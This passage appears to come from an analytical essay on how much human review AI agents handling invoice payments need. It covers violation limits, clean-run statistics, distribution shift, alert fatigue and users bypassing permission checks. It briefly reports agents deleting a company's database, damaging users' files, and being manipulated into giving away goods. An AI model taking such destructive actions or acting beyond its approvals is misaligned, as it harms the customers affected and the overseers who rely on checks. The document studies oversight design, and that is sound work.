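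Kaptein and colleagues propose maximising the value of the tasks that agents complete, subject to a limit on expected rule violations. Setting a limit is better than simply minimising violations, because software that blocks every task would cause none but produce nothing of value. However, the limit applies to an average. Under a limit of 0.1 expected violations, a late payment and a leaked customer database count equally unless the company weights violations by their cost, which the framework permits.

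The rule can also leave out other people's losses. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, customers of car rental firms arrived to find no record of their bookings. A company should include such losses in *L*, but that isn't entirely enough, because the company may choose to risk its own money, whereas a supplier who can't pay his staff because his payment went to a forger never agreed to the risk. This is a reason to keep a check even if it costs the company more than it saves the company.

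Some oversight has a purpose other than catching errors. If an agent rejects a job applicant, she may want a person to hear her objection and answer for the decision, even if the outcome stays the same. A court or a benefits office needs such a person for its decisions to be accepted as legitimate. The share of errors caught is a poor measure of this kind of review's value. The reviewer needs the time and authority to change the decision, so a quick approval is not enough.

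### How many clean runs justify less review?

Graduated autonomy means relaxing approval requirements step by step as an agent proves reliable. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent first only proposes actions, then acts with human checkpoints for consequential steps, and finally works alone within limited permissions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests minimum standards of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves its trial, similar to aircraft certification.

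Statistics can show how long a trial has to be. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The company needs about 1,500 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

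| Clean runs | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 6,700 | 0.045% |

Whether 1,500 clean runs are enough depends on how many wrong payments the reviewer catches. If a wrong payment loses $5,000 and a review costs $2, a reviewer who catches 89% of wrong payments is worth keeping until the failure rate falls below 0.045%, which takes about 6,700 clean runs to show. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the threshold is 0.29%, and about 1,000 clean runs are enough.

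The trial takes longer if each failure resets the count to zero. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that an operator needs 59 clean approvals in a row for a 5% limit, but that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to produce such a run. By the same calculation, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2% would need about 9,600 payments to produce 1,500 clean ones in a row. One with a rate of 0.02% would need about 1,750, so the test mostly delays agents that are barely good enough.

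A run should count as clean only if the payment was right, not just because nobody objected to it. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong payments, 1,500 approvals without a rejection show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5% (0.2% ÷ 0.136). The company should therefore count errors that appear later in bank statements and suppliers' complaints.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) bases an agent's promotion in each skill on how often people correct its work in that skill, and requires a person to authorise the promotion. This has the same weakness, because the correction rate falls both when the agent's work improves and when its reviewers stop looking closely, as the reviewers of pull requests may have done. Adding known errors to the queue would help the company tell the two apart.

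### When a clean record stops counting

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future runs resemble past ones. A new model breaks this assumption because it may make different mistakes, even if it is better on average. New tools give the agent ways to fail that the trial never included. Matching 1,500 invoices correctly is no evidence of how the invoice agent will edit bank details.

An attacker breaks the assumption in another way. Ordinary invoices arrive more or less by chance, but a forger keeps trying until a fake invoice gets through and then sends more like it. A thousand clean payments during a quiet period are therefore weak evidence of the failure rate under attack.

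Gardhouse and colleagues describe how an agent can perform well in one place but badly in another. Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine in its own offices, where the agent's performance improved substantially after an upgrade. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where users could easily manipulate its decisions. It gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

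Runs also have to be independent. If 1,400 of the 1,500 invoices came from one supplier with a simple layout, the agent has barely been tested on other suppliers' invoices. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies such statistical guarantees for agents and warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits don't test.

For rare kinds of decision, a company may never collect enough evidence. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) analysed 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, from order to payment, and grouped decisions by the current step, the type and value of the purchase, whether a person or software was acting, and what happened next. About one decision in eight belonged to a group with fewer than 1,000 examples in the whole log. An agent could not complete 1,500 clean runs in any of those groups, so the company would have to keep reviewing these decisions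 or accept a weaker guarantee.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that applies this caution. Its agents may read data and edit files in the user's own working folders without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit. The developers are collecting records of failures and corrections, and would remove an approval requirement only if the records showed that the agent could do that kind of action reliably.

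### Switching safeguards off and removing them too early

The main argument for lighter oversight is that people abandon controls that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it earns more when customers let its agents run longer.

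Independent evidence supports part of this claim. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users who auto-approve every action accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Its reports of damaged files don't show how common auto-approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer. According to research cited in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians become about 30% less likely to accept an alert with each additional one they receive during a patient's visit. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) distinguishes two possible causes: too much information to process, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Simpler prompts might reduce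 the overload, but reducing desensitisation requires repeating alerts less often.

On the other hand, a company that finds oversight inconvenient can easily persuade itself that it no longer needs any. It sees the saved time immediately, while serious losses are rare and may come months later. An agent that fails on 0.2% of payments has a 67% chance of completing its first 200 without an error. A company could remove reviews after such a trial without knowing that, if each error costs $5,000, the agent will lose it an average of $10 per payment.

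The reports of damaged files also support this argument. Users had switched off a control because it was annoying, and then an agent damaged their files. A control can be annoying and still be necessary. Its designers could have made it prompt users less often, or replaced it with an automated check, before users switched it off.

The invoice company could stop reviewing small payments to known accounts after 1,500 verified clean runs, and still have a clerk check one in 20 at random. These checks would cost $0.10 per payment. At 200 payments a week, the clerk would need 150 weeks to check another 1,500, so the company would also have to compare its records with the bank statement to notice a decline in the agent's performance sooner. The company would still require a phone call before any payment to a changed account, however good the agent's record, and would restart the count of clean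 runs for a new model.
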